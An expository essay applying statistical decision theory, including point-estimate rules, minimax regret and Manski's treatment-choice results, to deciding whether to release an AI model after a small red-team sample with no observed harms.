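# Deciding whether to release an AI model from a small red-team sample: point estimates and minimax-regret rules

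## What is the developer deciding, and what does a red-team sample say about it?

Red teaming means attacking an AI model, usually before release, to find out what harm it can be made to do. Testers write prompts, or have software write them, and count how often the model produces harmful output, such as another person's private data or usable instructions for a weapon. The developer then has to decide, from a result like no harms in 100 tests, whether to release the model or withhold it.

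With unlimited tests, the count of harms would settle whether to release the model, but 100 tests are too few, because a model that does harm once in every 300 uses will still get through 100 tests without a harm about seven times in ten. Statistical decision theory studies how to choose an action when the right one depends on an unknown quantity and the only evidence is a limited sample. One approach is to treat the observed harm rate as the true one and act on it. Another is to fix a plan before testing, choosing the one that falls least short of the best decision in the worst case. Statisticians and economists developed both approaches, and much of the detailed work concerns doctors choosing treatments. Applying them to the release of AI models is largely a matter of translating those medical results, which fit well in some places and less well in others.

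### What release is worth

Suppose that each use of the released model brings a benefit b, and that each harm costs a loss L. Write p for the harm rate, the probability that one use of the released model produces the harm in question. The average value of a use is then b − Lp. Withholding the model brings no benefit and no harm, so its value is zero. Release is the right decision when b − Lp is at least zero, which means when p is at most

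p* = b/L.

This is the tolerable harm rate. At exactly p* the two decisions are equally good.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company has a model that answers customers' questions about their bills. Each conversation saves 50 cents of staff time after running costs, so b is $0.50. The harm is that the model reveals another customer's account details. The company puts the full cost of one such disclosure, including the cost to the customer, at $500, so L is $500. Then p* is 0.50/500, or 0.001. At that rate, a million conversations would save $500,000 in staff time and lead to a thousand disclosures, which would also cost $500,000.

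Both numbers are measured relative to withholding the model. If the human staff also disclose someone's details once in every 10,000 conversations, release avoids five cents of expected harm per conversation, which has to be added to its benefit. That raises p* to 0.0011. The estimate of L usually matters far more. Someone who puts the cost of a disclosure at $5,000 gets a tolerable rate of one in 10,000, and testing the model can't settle a disagreement about that cost.

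If we divide all payoffs by L, release is worth p* − p per use and withholding is still worth zero. A developer that releases a model whose harm rate is above p* loses p − p* per use compared with the right decision. If it withholds a model whose harm rate is below p*, it loses p* − p. Multiplying by L turns these losses back into money. Wrongly releasing a billing model with a harm rate of 0.003 costs 0.002 × $500, or $1 per conversation. Wrongly withholding a billing model costs at most 50 cents per conversation, when the model never does harm. A wrong release can cost much more, up to 1 − p* before multiplying by L.

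The medical problem behind this set-up has the same shape. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, considers a clinician who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment without knowing whether the patient is ill. A patient with a sore throat may have a streptococcal infection or only an irritation, and the clinician can wait for the throat culture or prescribe an antibiotic at once, side effects and all. Surveillance is better if the patient is well and treatment is better if the patient is ill, so there is some probability of illness at which the two are equally good. Call surveillance A and treatment B, and write U(A, 0) for the patient's welfare under surveillance when there is no illness, U(A, 1) when there is, and likewise for B. The threshold is

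p* = [U(A, 0) − U(B, 0)] / {[U(A, 0) − U(B, 0)] + [U(B, 1) − U(A, 1)]}.

Releasing the model corresponds to surveillance, and withholding it corresponds to treatment. A use without harm is worth b, a use with harm is worth b − L, and withholding is worth zero either way. The formula becomes b/(b + L − b), which is b/L again. L must be larger than b, since otherwise even a certain harm would be worth accepting. Because a withheld model does no harm, this corresponds to the special case in Manski's paper where treatment eliminates the disease.

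Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the threshold to medical papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980, and find the same structure in lending and fraud detection. The American Society of Clinical Oncology uses such a threshold in a guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 0.0166. In all these cases, the decision-maker only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold.

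### What 100 tests can show

Suppose the developer of the billing model runs 100 tests and finds no harm. Its tolerable harm rate is 0.001.

If the tests are independent and each has the same probability p of producing the harm, the number of harms k in n tests follows the binomial distribution. The order of the results carries no information about p, so the count is all the developer needs to keep. The probability of seeing exactly k harms is

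P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

For a clean sheet, meaning a sample with no observed harm, this reduces to (1 − p)^n. The table applies it to several harm rates the billing model might have. The last column gives the loss per use from deciding wrongly, divided by L as above.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet in 100 tests | Better decision | Cost of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
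| 0 | 100% | release | 0.001 |
| 0.0005 | 95% | release | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 90% | either | 0 |
| 0.002 | 82% | withhold | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 37% | withhold | 0.009 |
| 0.03 | 5% | withhold | 0.029 |

Finding no harmful responses in the sample is decent evidence against a harm rate of 0.03, but it is close to useless for distinguishing between rates near the tolerable one, where the developer most needs help. A model at half the tolerable rate passes 95% of the time, and one at twice the tolerable rate passes 82% of the time. A developer who thought the two equally likely before testing would still put the chance of the worse one at 46% after the model passed.

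This is because 100 tests are few for a harm this rare. A model whose harm rate is exactly the tolerable rate p* would produce np* harms in n tests on average, and here that expected tolerable count is 0.1. A good model and a moderately bad one would therefore both probably produce no harms in the sample.

Larger test sets have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two models on a benchmark of 520 prompts, one with a harm rate of 0.001 and the other with half that rate. A test with no harms is 0.77 times as probable from the worse model as from the better one, and a test with exactly one harm is 1.54 times as probable. Both results are weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

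All of this relies on the binomial assumptions, which red-team tests often fit poorly. Ten prompts reworded ten times each may give much closer to ten tests' worth of information than 100. A more basic problem is that the measured harm rate, as Kaur points out, depends on how the testers elicit harm, what they score as harmful and how they choose their prompts, so it can change while the model stays the same. A patient's risk of illness depends much less on how the patient is examined. For now, we can assume that the tests resemble real use closely enough for the measured rate to match the rate in real use.

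### A plan for every count

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, studied decision functions, which are plans that assign an action to every sample that might turn up. For the developer, this means a decision rule, fixed before testing, that gives either a decision or a probability of release for each possible number of harms k from 0 to n. "Release if there are no harms and withhold otherwise" is a decision rule. So are "release if there is at most one harm" and "withhold whatever happens". A rule could also call for a coin toss after exactly one harm.

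Wald proposed judging a rule by its average performance over all the samples that might come up, even though the developer will see only one. The developer can calculate this average for any given harm rate, because the binomial formula gives the probability of every count. To get from the observed count to the probability of each harm rate, it would also need a prior, a probability distribution over harm rates that it holds before testing. Many developers won't have a prior they would defend. Wald's method doesn't need one, but its guarantees apply to the rule and the testing procedure. As *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) notes, such a guarantee concerns the average loss across samples and leaves open how good the recommendation from one particular sample is.

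### Regret and maximum regret

The cost of a wrong decision, p − p* or p* − p, is the loss at one known harm rate. A rule sometimes leads to the wrong decision and sometimes to the right one, depending on the luck of the sample. Its expected regret at harm rate p is therefore

(probability that the rule gives the wrong decision at p) × |p − p*|.

Suppose the developer releases the model only if 100 tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.002, the developer should withhold the model, but this rule will release it 82% of the time. Each wrong release has a regret of 0.001, so the expected regret is about 0.0008, or 41 cents a conversation in the billing case. If the true rate is 0.0005, the developer should release the model, but the rule will withhold it 5% of the time. Withholding it has a regret of 0.0005, so the expected regret is about one cent a conversation.

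Researchers testing hypotheses usually fix the probabilities of the two kinds of error by convention, rather than weighing the errors by their size. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, gives a made-up example. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average with the standard treatment. A new drug will give them either a third of a year or five years. A conventional trial has a 5% chance of adopting the drug when it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it when it is better. The first error shortens life by two thirds of a year, so the expected regret is a thirtieth of a year. The second shortens it by four years, so the expected regret is four fifths of a year. Swapping the two percentages cuts the larger regret to a fifth of a year. The conventional trial therefore has a higher chance of making the more harmful error, and nothing in the theory of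 testing explains why it should.

The developer doesn't know p, so it can't say which regret applies. It can list the harm rates it considers possible, called the state space, and find the rate at which a given rule has the highest expected regret. That regret is the rule's maximum regret. For example, consider two rules that ignore the test results, with p* at 0.001 and every rate from 0 to 1 considered possible. "Always withhold" does worst when the model is harmless, with a regret of 0.001. "Always release" does worst when every use causes harm, with a regret of 0.999. If the developer could rule out all rates above 0.01, the maximum regret of "always release" would fall to 0.009, so the choice of state space can matter a good deal.

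*Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the most a decision-maker would have to pay if they had to compensate everyone for the effects of a wrong decision.

There remains the choice among rules, for which the literature has mainly considered three criteria:

- Expected welfare under a prior: choose the rule with the highest welfare, averaged over the possible samples and over the harm rates as the prior weights them.
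- Maximin: choose the rule whose expected welfare is highest at the harm rate where that rule does worst.
- Minimax regret: choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

Maximin and minimax regret sound alike but can lead to very different decisions. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that maximin is based on the worst outcome in absolute terms, while minimax regret is based on the worst outcome relative to the best achievable. In absolute terms, withholding is never worth less than zero, while any rule that sometimes leads to release is worth less than zero at some harm rate above p*. A developer who uses maximin and considers every harm rate possible will therefore withhold the model even after a million clean tests.

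### Wald, Savage and the return of regret

Wald set out the general decision problem in 1939, including the minimax principle. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts how a US Navy captain complained in 1943 that statisticians demanded absurd numbers of test firings, when an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which method was better. Within months, Wald developed a procedure for stopping a test early. He later recast the statistician's problem as a game against Nature, in which Nature picks the true state and the statistician picks the decision function. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used results on two-person games to prove that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. He published a book with the same title in 1950.

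Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, reviewed Wald's book in 1951. By Giocoli's account, Savage defined the loss from an action as the difference between the most one could have earned in the true state and what one did earn, and complained that Wald had failed to distinguish this from negative income. The two measures differ when a developer doesn't release a harmless model. The developer's income is zero, so the loss measured as negative income is also zero, but by Savage's measure the developer has lost p* on every use that never took place. Minimizing the worst negative income gives maximin, and minimizing the worst of Savage's losses gives minimax regret. The word "regret" came into use with Savage's 1954 book, though he adopted it only half-heartedly.

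Interest then declined. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, dates the end of the early period to the 1970s and suggests that it ended because statisticians had come to treat inference as a goal in itself and because the mathematics was hard to apply to real problems. The revival in economics owes most to Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, which applied minimax regret to choosing treatments with data from a randomized experiment. Jörg Stoye, Alex Tetenov and others have since derived exact rules and bounds for problems of this type.

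### Acting as if the estimate were true

Most people with a sample and a decision to make estimate the unknown quantity and then take whatever action would be best if the estimate were correct. Manski calls this as-if optimization, and others call it plug-in or two-step decision making. In the release problem, the obvious estimate is k/n, so the point-estimate rule is to release if k/n is at most p*.

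Suppose the developer runs 100 tests and the tolerable rate of harm is 0.001. If there are no harms, the estimate is zero, which is below 0.001, so the developer releases. If there is one harm, the estimate is 0.01, which is ten times the tolerable rate, so the developer withholds. No sample of 100 can give an estimate between those two, so the point-estimate rule is equivalent to releasing only when the tests produce no harms.

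Manski describes procedures like this as going from data to inference to decision, whereas Wald's decision functions can go straight from data to decision. A developer could adopt the rule "release if there is at most one harm in 100" because of how it performs across the possible harm rates, without stating a belief about the actual rate. None of the three criteria above involves an estimate. The same rule can come from either route, and its regret doesn't depend on which one the developer took, so one can compare the point-estimate rule with any other by regret.

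A developer may still have practical reasons to base the decision on an estimate. The calculation is much easier. Manski also notes that analysts and decision makers often work in different places, and that decision makers see only what the analysts report. A release committee that receives a harm rate from its red team without the underlying counts can only choose among rules that start from that rate.

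The theoretical argument for as-if optimization is that k/n approaches the true harm rate as the number of tests grows. Manski replies that this convergence does not establish how well the rule performs with the finite sample a decision-maker has.

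## Is it safe to act on the observed harm rate as if it were the true one?

Acting on the observed harm rate is not safe with 100 tests and a tolerable harm rate of one in 1,000. If the developer of the billing model follows the point-estimate rule, its maximum regret is about 3.3 times what it would be if it withheld the model regardless of the results. The rule also has a higher maximum regret than always withholding whenever a barely tolerable model would produce, on average, far less than one harm in the sample.

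Manski's 2021 analysis of surveillance and aggressive treatment gives the exact maximum regret of as-if optimization for a clinician who has seen one patient, and an upper bound for any number of patients. It also gives the best choice for a clinician who has seen none.

### From the clinic to the release decision

Manski measures welfare on a scale where surveillance is worth 1 if the patient is well and 0 if the patient is ill. Treatment is worth U_B in either case, between 0 and 1, because it cures the illness but has side effects. Surveillance is then the better choice when the probability of illness is at most 1 − U_B.

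We can apply his formulas to a release decision by giving a harmless use of the model the value 1 and a harmful use the value 0. A harmless use is worth L more than a harmful use, and withholding is worth L − b more than a harmful use, so withholding has the value (L − b)/L, or 1 − p*, on this scale.

| In the clinic | In the release decision | For the billing model |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Release | |
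| Aggressive treatment | Withholding | |
| Probability of illness | Harm rate p | unknown |
| Welfare of treatment, U_B | 1 − p* | 0.999 |
| Threshold, 1 − U_B | Tolerable harm rate p* | 0.001 |
| Patients observed, and how many were ill | n tests, and k harms | 100 tests |

Withholding the billing model is therefore almost as good as releasing a harmless one. It falls short by only a thousandth of the difference in value between a harmless use and a harmful one.

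Manski also assumes that the choice of care doesn't affect whether the patient is ill. For the developer, this means that releasing the model doesn't change its harm rate. This assumption is stronger for a model than for a sore throat, because people who attack a released model learn from each other, but we will use it for now.

### Deciding with no tests, or with one

Suppose the developer has run no tests and knows only that the harm rate is between some lowest value p_m and some highest value p_M, with p* in between. The regret from releasing is greatest at p_M, where it equals p_M − p*, and the regret from withholding is greatest at p_m, where it equals p* − p_m. Under Manski's Proposition 1, a developer who can't mix the two decisions should choose the one with the smaller maximum regret, which means releasing if the midpoint of the range is below p* and withholding if it is above.

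If a developer considers every harm rate from 0 to 1 possible, the midpoint is one half, so it should withhold any untested model whose tolerable rate is below one half. For the billing model, this gives a maximum regret of 0.001, or 50 cents a conversation. A rule that uses test results ought to do better.

Now suppose the developer runs a single test and believes it. It releases the model if the test produces no harm and withholds it otherwise. If p is below p*, the mistake is to withhold, which happens with probability p, so the expected regret is p(p* − p). This is largest when p is half of p*, where it equals p*²/4. If p is above p*, the mistake is to release, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected regret is (1 − p)(p − p*). This is largest halfway between p* and 1, where it equals (1 − p*)²/4. Manski's Proposition 3 combines the two:

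maximum regret = ¼ × the larger of p*² and (1 − p*)².

When p* is one half, acting on one test reduces the maximum regret to 1/16, from 1/2 for either decision made without data. As p* gets smaller, the maximum regret of acting on one test rises towards 1/4, while that of always withholding, which is p*, falls towards zero. The two are equal when p* is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. If the tolerable rate is lower than that, the developer does better to withhold the model than to act on one test. For the billing model, acting on one test has a maximum regret of 0.2495, about 250 times that of withholding.

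Treating the observed harm rate as the true one is less risky after a hundred tests than after one, but it is still risky.

### A hundred tests

Manski notes that the maximum regret usually has no explicit formula when there is more than one observation, and he recommends computing it numerically. But when the expected tolerable count np* is below 1, the most important part of the maximum regret does have a formula, which follows from the binomial distribution in a few lines.

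If np* is below 1, a single harm already puts the estimate above p*, so the point-estimate rule means releasing only on a clean sheet. For a model that the developer should withhold, the expected regret is

(p − p*) × (1 − p)^n.

As p rises, each wrong release costs more but becomes less likely. The product is largest where its derivative is zero, which requires 1 − p = n(p − p*), or

p = (1 + np*)/(n + 1).

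Putting this value back into the expression gives the maximum regret from wrong release:

A = (1 − p*)^(n+1) × n^n/(n + 1)^(n+1).

With n = 1 this is (1 − p*)²/4, which agrees with Proposition 3.

For the billing model, the worst harm rate is 1.1/101, or about 0.011. A model with that harm rate passes all 100 tests about a third of the time, and each use of it after release loses about 0.0099. A is therefore about 0.0033, or $1.65 a conversation.

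Wrongly withholding the model causes little regret here. The expected regret is (p* − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^n], which peaks at about 0.00002, or one cent a conversation, when p is about half the tolerable rate. The maximum regret of the point-estimate rule therefore comes from wrongly releasing the model, and is 0.0033, compared with 0.001 for a developer that ignores the tests and withholds.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tests, keeping p* at 0.001.

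| Tests | Worst harm rate for the point-estimate rule | Its maximum regret | Compared with always withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 250 times |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.035 | 35 times |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.0069 | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0033 | 3.3 times |
| 278 | 0.0046 | 0.0010 | equal |
| 500 | 0.0030 | 0.00045 | 0.45 times |

The last column depends almost entirely on np*. When n is large, A is close to e^−(1 + np*)/n, and dividing by p* gives e^−(1 + np*)/(np*). This ratio equals 1 when np* is about 0.28, which means 278 tests for the billing model. At a tolerable rate of one in 10,000, the point-estimate rule needs about 2,800 tests to match the maximum regret of always withholding. With only 100 tests, its maximum regret is 36 times as large.

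Breaking even is a low standard, since it only means the developer does no worse than it would by ignoring the results. The number of tests needed for a good enough estimate is a separate question.

### A guarantee that is too loose to help

Manski's Proposition 4 does cover every sample size. Take any margin δ above zero, and let M be the larger of p* − p_m and p_M − p*, the most that a wrong decision could cost. Then the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule is at most

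δ + M × exp(−2nδ²).

If the true harm rate is within δ of p*, the regret from a wrong decision is at most δ. If it is further away, the developer decides wrongly only when the estimate is off by more than δ. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the probability of such an error to exp(−2nδ²), and the regret from it is at most M.

The developer can choose the δ that makes the bound smallest. For the billing model with 100 tests, that δ is about 0.14 and gives a bound of about 0.16, or $80 a conversation. This is nearly 50 times the exact figure, and it is useless for deciding whether to release a model that saves 50 cents a conversation. The bound doesn't fall below 0.001 until about 5.5 million tests, while the exact figure falls below it at 278.

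The bound is this loose because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every harm rate, including one half, where the share of harms varies most from sample to sample. With 100 tests, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05 at a harm rate of one half but only 0.01 at a harm rate of 0.01. Manski says that the bound is not sharp, meaning that the true maximum can lie below it.

The bound still shows that the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule goes to zero as the number of tests grows, whatever the tolerable rate, so acting on the estimate is safe with enough tests.

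### Why a clean sheet is a poor estimate

When red-teaming finds no harm, the estimated harm rate is zero. Comparing that estimate with p* ignores how often a much worse model would also pass (37% of the time at a harm rate of 0.01) and how much harm releasing it would do. If the estimate is wrong, it must be too low, because a harm rate can't be below zero.

Dominitz and Manski point out that acting on the estimate leads to the wrong decision only if the estimate and the true rate are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the true rate is 0.011, an estimate of zero is off by about one percentage point, which would be good enough for many purposes, but the decision is still wrong if the threshold lies between the two. A much larger error does no harm if both are on the same side. Mean squared error, a common measure of an estimate's accuracy, doesn't involve the threshold.

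Dominitz and Manski (2024) make a similar criticism of machine learning in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* ("OOS" means "out of sample"). Researchers usually judge an algorithm by its accuracy on test data, which doesn't show how the algorithm would have done with other samples or how serious its mistakes are. The same two problems arise when a developer releases a model because it "behaved safely in 100% of tests".

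The point-estimate rule's expected regret is above 0.001 at every harm rate from about 0.0023 to about 0.034, so the result does not depend on a single unlucky rate. *Producing Policy Recommendations* notes that the worst cases in this literature are often too extreme to be plausible in practice, a known weakness of minimax methods. That is less of a problem here, because the point-estimate rule does worst with a model that discloses someone's details about once in 92 conversations, which is a plausible rate. The rule of always withholding does have an extreme worst case, a model that never does harm.

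A developer with a definite opinion about its model could still reasonably prefer the point-estimate rule. Suppose it thinks the model is either harmless or has a harm rate of 0.011. The point-estimate rule then has the lower average regret if the developer's probability for the 0.011 rate, before testing, is below about 23%. The case against the rule is strongest for developers that have no such opinion, or none they could defend to others.

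### Estimates do well in medical trials

There is good evidence for as-if optimization, but it comes from a different kind of problem. When doctors use a trial to choose between two treatments, the natural rule is to adopt the one with the better average outcome. Manski reports that this empirical success rule comes close to the minimax-regret rule in common trial designs. He and Tetenov also compared it with conventional hypothesis tests, for treatments that either succeed or fail. Manski writes that the empirical success rule was always much closer to optimal than the tests were, across a wide range of sample sizes and designs.

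In those trials, either treatment could be better by any amount, so mistakes in the two directions can be equally harmful. The same is true of surveillance and treatment when the threshold is one half. Dominitz and Manski computed that, with that threshold, ten observations from each of four groups of patients cut the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.04. Manski notes that the machine-learning literature on classification has also assumed losses that put the threshold at one half.

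When the harm is rare, the two possible errors in the release decision carry very unequal losses. For the billing model, the largest loss from wrongly releasing is 999 times the largest loss from wrongly withholding. The developer therefore needs a rule that favours withholding, but comparing k/n with p* favours neither option.

### Could the developer keep the estimate and change the threshold?

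The threshold p* is right for a developer that knows the harm rate. Dominitz and Manski argue that it may not be the best threshold to apply to an estimate, and they study how to choose the threshold and the estimate together.

With 100 tests, changing the threshold does little to help the developer. Any threshold from zero to just under 0.01 leads to the same decisions. A threshold of 0.01 would also allow release after one harm, which raises the maximum regret. A threshold below zero means always withholding the model, which has the smallest maximum regret of these options. To reduce it further, the developer needs a rule that releases the model only some of the time when the tests find no harms.

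A badly chosen threshold can also lead to bad decisions when the estimates are good. Dominitz and Manski consider two equally large groups of patients who need different thresholds and a clinician who uses 0.5 for both. If the right thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, the clinician's maximum regret is 0.3, even with exact knowledge of both groups' illness probabilities. Ignoring those probabilities and choosing the better default for each group would lower the maximum regret to 0.2. A company that applies one acceptable failure rate to every product and kind of harm could make the same mistake.

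In another of their examples, with four groups and a single threshold, maximum regret is 0.28 with exact knowledge and 0.18 with samples of ten from each group. The samples do better because the shared threshold is wrong for some groups, and chance sometimes puts an estimate on the side of it that leads to the right decision. When each group has its own correct threshold, maximum regret is zero with exact knowledge and 0.04 with the samples.

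The developer could also act on a range of harm rates instead of a single estimate. Manski describes this as treating a set estimate as if it were accurate, and says that using confidence sets this way is a topic for future research. After 100 clean tests, the usual 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.03, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. If the developer applies Proposition 1 to the range from 0 to 0.03, it withholds the model because the midpoint, 0.015, is far above 0.001. For this model and this number of tests, acting on the range therefore has a smaller maximum regret than acting on the estimate.

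### Ruling out some harm rates before testing

A smaller state space can reduce the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule too. Suppose the developer can rule out harm rates above 0.005. The expected regret from wrong release is still rising at that point, so the worst case is now 0.005 itself:

(0.005 − 0.001) × 0.995^100 = 0.0024.

That is lower than 0.0033 but still 2.4 times the maximum regret of always withholding. The table compares the three rules under different limits.

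| Highest harm rate considered possible | Release on a clean sheet | Always withhold | Always release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.005 | 0.0024 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ruling out very high harm rates makes no difference to the point-estimate rule, because the tests would almost always catch a model that harmful. The rule beats always withholding only if the developer can rule out every harm rate above about 0.0023. A developer that could be sure of this before testing would already know most of what it hoped to learn from the 100 tests.

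Raising the lowest possible harm rate can make the point-estimate rule worse relative to always withholding, even though the developer knows more. Suppose the developer is confident that the rate is between 0.0005 and 0.0035. The maximum regret of the point-estimate rule falls to 0.0018, but that of always withholding falls to 0.0005, since the model can no longer be harmless. The point-estimate rule's maximum regret is now 3.5 times that of always withholding.

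A developer could get limits like these from an earlier version of the model. Suppose that version handled a million conversations and disclosed customers' details in 2,000 of them, a rate of 0.002. If the developer believes retraining changed the rate by at most 0.003, the new rate is at most 0.005. Manski calls this a bounded-variation assumption and uses it to relate the probabilities of illness in different groups of patients.

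The same assumption lets a decision-maker use data from a similar group. In an example from Dominitz and Manski, a doctor must decide whether to refer a woman with cirrhosis to a liver specialist. The probability that her disease is severe is between 0.2 and 0.6, the threshold for referral is 0.4, and the probability for similar men differs by at most 0.1. With data on ten women and ten men, using only the women gives a maximum regret of 0.040, and weighting everyone equally gives 0.041. Giving each woman about three times the weight of each man reduces it to 0.030. A developer could combine tests of the old and new models in the same way, but it would need a much tighter assumption, because a limit of 0.1 on the difference between their harm rates is no help if the tolerable rate is 0.001.

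The developer also has to believe the limit it assumes for the harm rate. Manski insists that one should judge a rule over all the states the decision-maker thinks possible, not only those in a convenient model. If the developer assumes a maximum of 0.005 to get a better result but thinks the rate could be 0.011, its maximum regret is still 0.0033.

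## What does the minimax-regret rule say to do with the same sample?

For the billing model and its 100 tests, the minimax-regret rule is to release the model with probability 0.23 if no test produces harm, and to withhold it if any test does. A developer who followed the rule literally would draw a random number after 100 harmless tests to decide whether to release the model. The rule's maximum regret is about 0.00077, or 38 cents a conversation, compared with 50 cents for always withholding and $1.65 for the point-estimate rule.

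To find this rule, the developer can first discard nearly all possible rules, then look for the one that balances the two kinds of mistake.

### Why a threshold is enough

A decision rule for 100 tests gives a release probability for each of the 101 possible harm counts. Even without randomising, there are 2^101 such rules, and most are bad. Suppose one rule is to release after exactly one harm and withhold otherwise, and another is to release with probability 0.1 after no harms and withhold otherwise. At the tolerable harm rate of 0.001, both lead to release about 9% of the time. At a rate of 0.0005, where release is right, the first rule leads to release 4.8% of the time and the second 9.5%. At 0.01, where release is wrong, the first leads to release 37% of the time and the second 3.7%. The second rule is better on both sides of the tolerable rate, so there is no reason to use the first.

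The trade works because one harm is np/(1 − p) times as probable as no harm, and this ratio rises with p. More generally, a higher count is stronger evidence for a higher harm rate. If a rule makes release more likely after more harms than after fewer, the developer can improve it by moving release probability from the higher count to the lower one. The same trade improves a rule that randomises at two counts, and the developer can repeat it until one of the two decisions is certain.

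Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, prove a set of results by repeating trades like this over pairs of counts. Their planner knows the success rate of a standard treatment and has a trial of an innovation in which each patient either succeeds or fails. Withholding the model corresponds to the standard treatment, with a known success rate of 1 − p*. Releasing it corresponds to the innovation, and a test without harm is a success. For this problem they use a theorem that Karlin and Rubin proved in 1956. The only rules worth considering have a critical count c and a probability d:

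- release if k is below c
- release with probability d if k equals c
- withhold if k is above c.

For any other rule, some threshold rule does at least as well at every harm rate and better at some. The theorem can't choose among the threshold rules, because a more lenient one is better at every harm rate below p* and worse at every rate above it. (Formally the result leaves out harm rates of exactly 0 and 1, but regret changes smoothly with the harm rate, so this doesn't affect the maximum.)

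The point-estimate rule is a threshold rule, and so are always withholding and any conventional one-sided hypothesis test.

The developer may have to randomise at the threshold because harms come in whole numbers. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) explains that a plain cut-off is enough with normally distributed data, since a continuous measurement has no chance of landing exactly on it. But the number of harms quite often equals the critical count c, and changing c by one can be much too large an adjustment.

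The two numbers add up to a single measure of leniency, t = c + d, where a higher t means a more lenient rule. Always withholding has t = 0, releasing on a clean sample has t = 1, and the rule for the billing model has t = 0.23.

### Balancing the two worst cases

Write R(p) for the probability that a rule leads to release when the harm rate is p. The minimax-regret rule is the threshold rule for which

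max over p > p* of (p − p*) × R(p) = max over p < p* of (p* − p) × [1 − R(p)].

The left side is the worst regret from wrong release and the right side is the worst regret from wrong withholding. Manski and Tetenov credit this condition to Stoye (2005). *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) derives exact rules for this design, known as "testing an innovation", and for designs in which both treatments are uncertain.

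The maximum regret is the larger of the two sides, and it is smallest when they are equal. Under the point-estimate rule with 100 tests, the left side is 0.0033 and the right side is 0.00002. Making the rule stricter lowers the left side and raises the right, so the maximum regret falls until the two are equal. Beyond that point, a stricter rule raises the maximum regret.

At t = 0 the developer never releases, so wrong release causes no regret, and at the largest t it always releases, so wrong withholding causes none. Manski and Tetenov prove that as t increases, the maximum regret from wrong release rises continuously and the maximum regret from wrong withholding falls continuously, so exactly one threshold rule makes them equal.

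### The rule for a rare harm

The condition has a simple solution when the expected tolerable count np* is well below 1. If the developer releases with probability d after a sample with no harms and withholds after any harm, the maximum regret from wrong release is d × A. Here A is the point-estimate rule's maximum regret from wrong release, which was 0.0033 for the billing model in the previous section.

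A wrong withholding costs most when the model is harmless. A harmless model always passes the tests, so the developer withholds it only when the random draw goes against it, with probability 1 − d, and loses p* each time. Setting the two sides equal gives dA = (1 − d)p*, so

d = p*/(A + p*)

and the maximum regret is

A × p*/(A + p*).

With A at 0.0033 and p* at 0.001, d is 0.23 and the maximum regret is 0.00077.

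The maximum regret also equals (1 − d)p*, so using the tests lowers it by a proportion d compared with always withholding. A hundred tests lower it by only 23%.

The formula for d assumes that wrongly withholding a model causes the most regret when the model is harmless. If d is large, a model with a small positive harm rate can cause more regret, since the developer may withhold it either because of the draw or because testing found a harm. The regret from wrong withholding is a concave function of p below p*, so checking its slope at p = 0 is enough. A harmless model remains the worst case as long as np*² is at most A, which for a small p* means an expected tolerable count of up to about 0.48.

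The minimax-regret rule has a lower maximum expected regret than the point-estimate rule. Its expected regret is lower for every model that should not be released, but higher for every model that should. For example, if the billing model's harm rate is 0.0005, the expected regret is 0.0004 under the minimax-regret rule and only 0.00002 under the point-estimate rule.

Narrowing the range of possible harm rates changes d. If the developer can rule out rates above 0.005, the point-estimate rule's maximum regret from wrongly releasing a model falls from 0.0033 to 0.0024. The same calculation then gives d = 0.29 and a maximum regret of 0.00071. If the rate must lie between 0.0005 and 0.0035, wrongly withholding a model causes the most regret when its rate is 0.0005. Then d is 0.22 and the maximum regret is 0.0004, compared with 0.0005 for always withholding and 0.0018 for the point-estimate rule.

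### A game against Nature

*Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) describes the minimax-regret rule as the decision maker's equilibrium strategy in a game against Nature like Wald's. Nature may pick the harm rate at random, and its payoff is the developer's expected regret.

*Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) shows that regret in choosing between two treatments can be high only if they differ a lot, but the more they differ, the easier it is to tell them apart from the sample. The same trade-off applies to the billing model, where the point-estimate rule's regret is highest at a harm rate of about 0.011.

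Nature can't simply pick 0.011, though, because the developer would respond by always withholding. Nor can it always pick a harmless model, because the developer would then always release. In equilibrium Nature picks 0.011 with probability 0.23 and a harmless model with probability 0.77. (The first probability equals d, because both come from balancing A against p*.)

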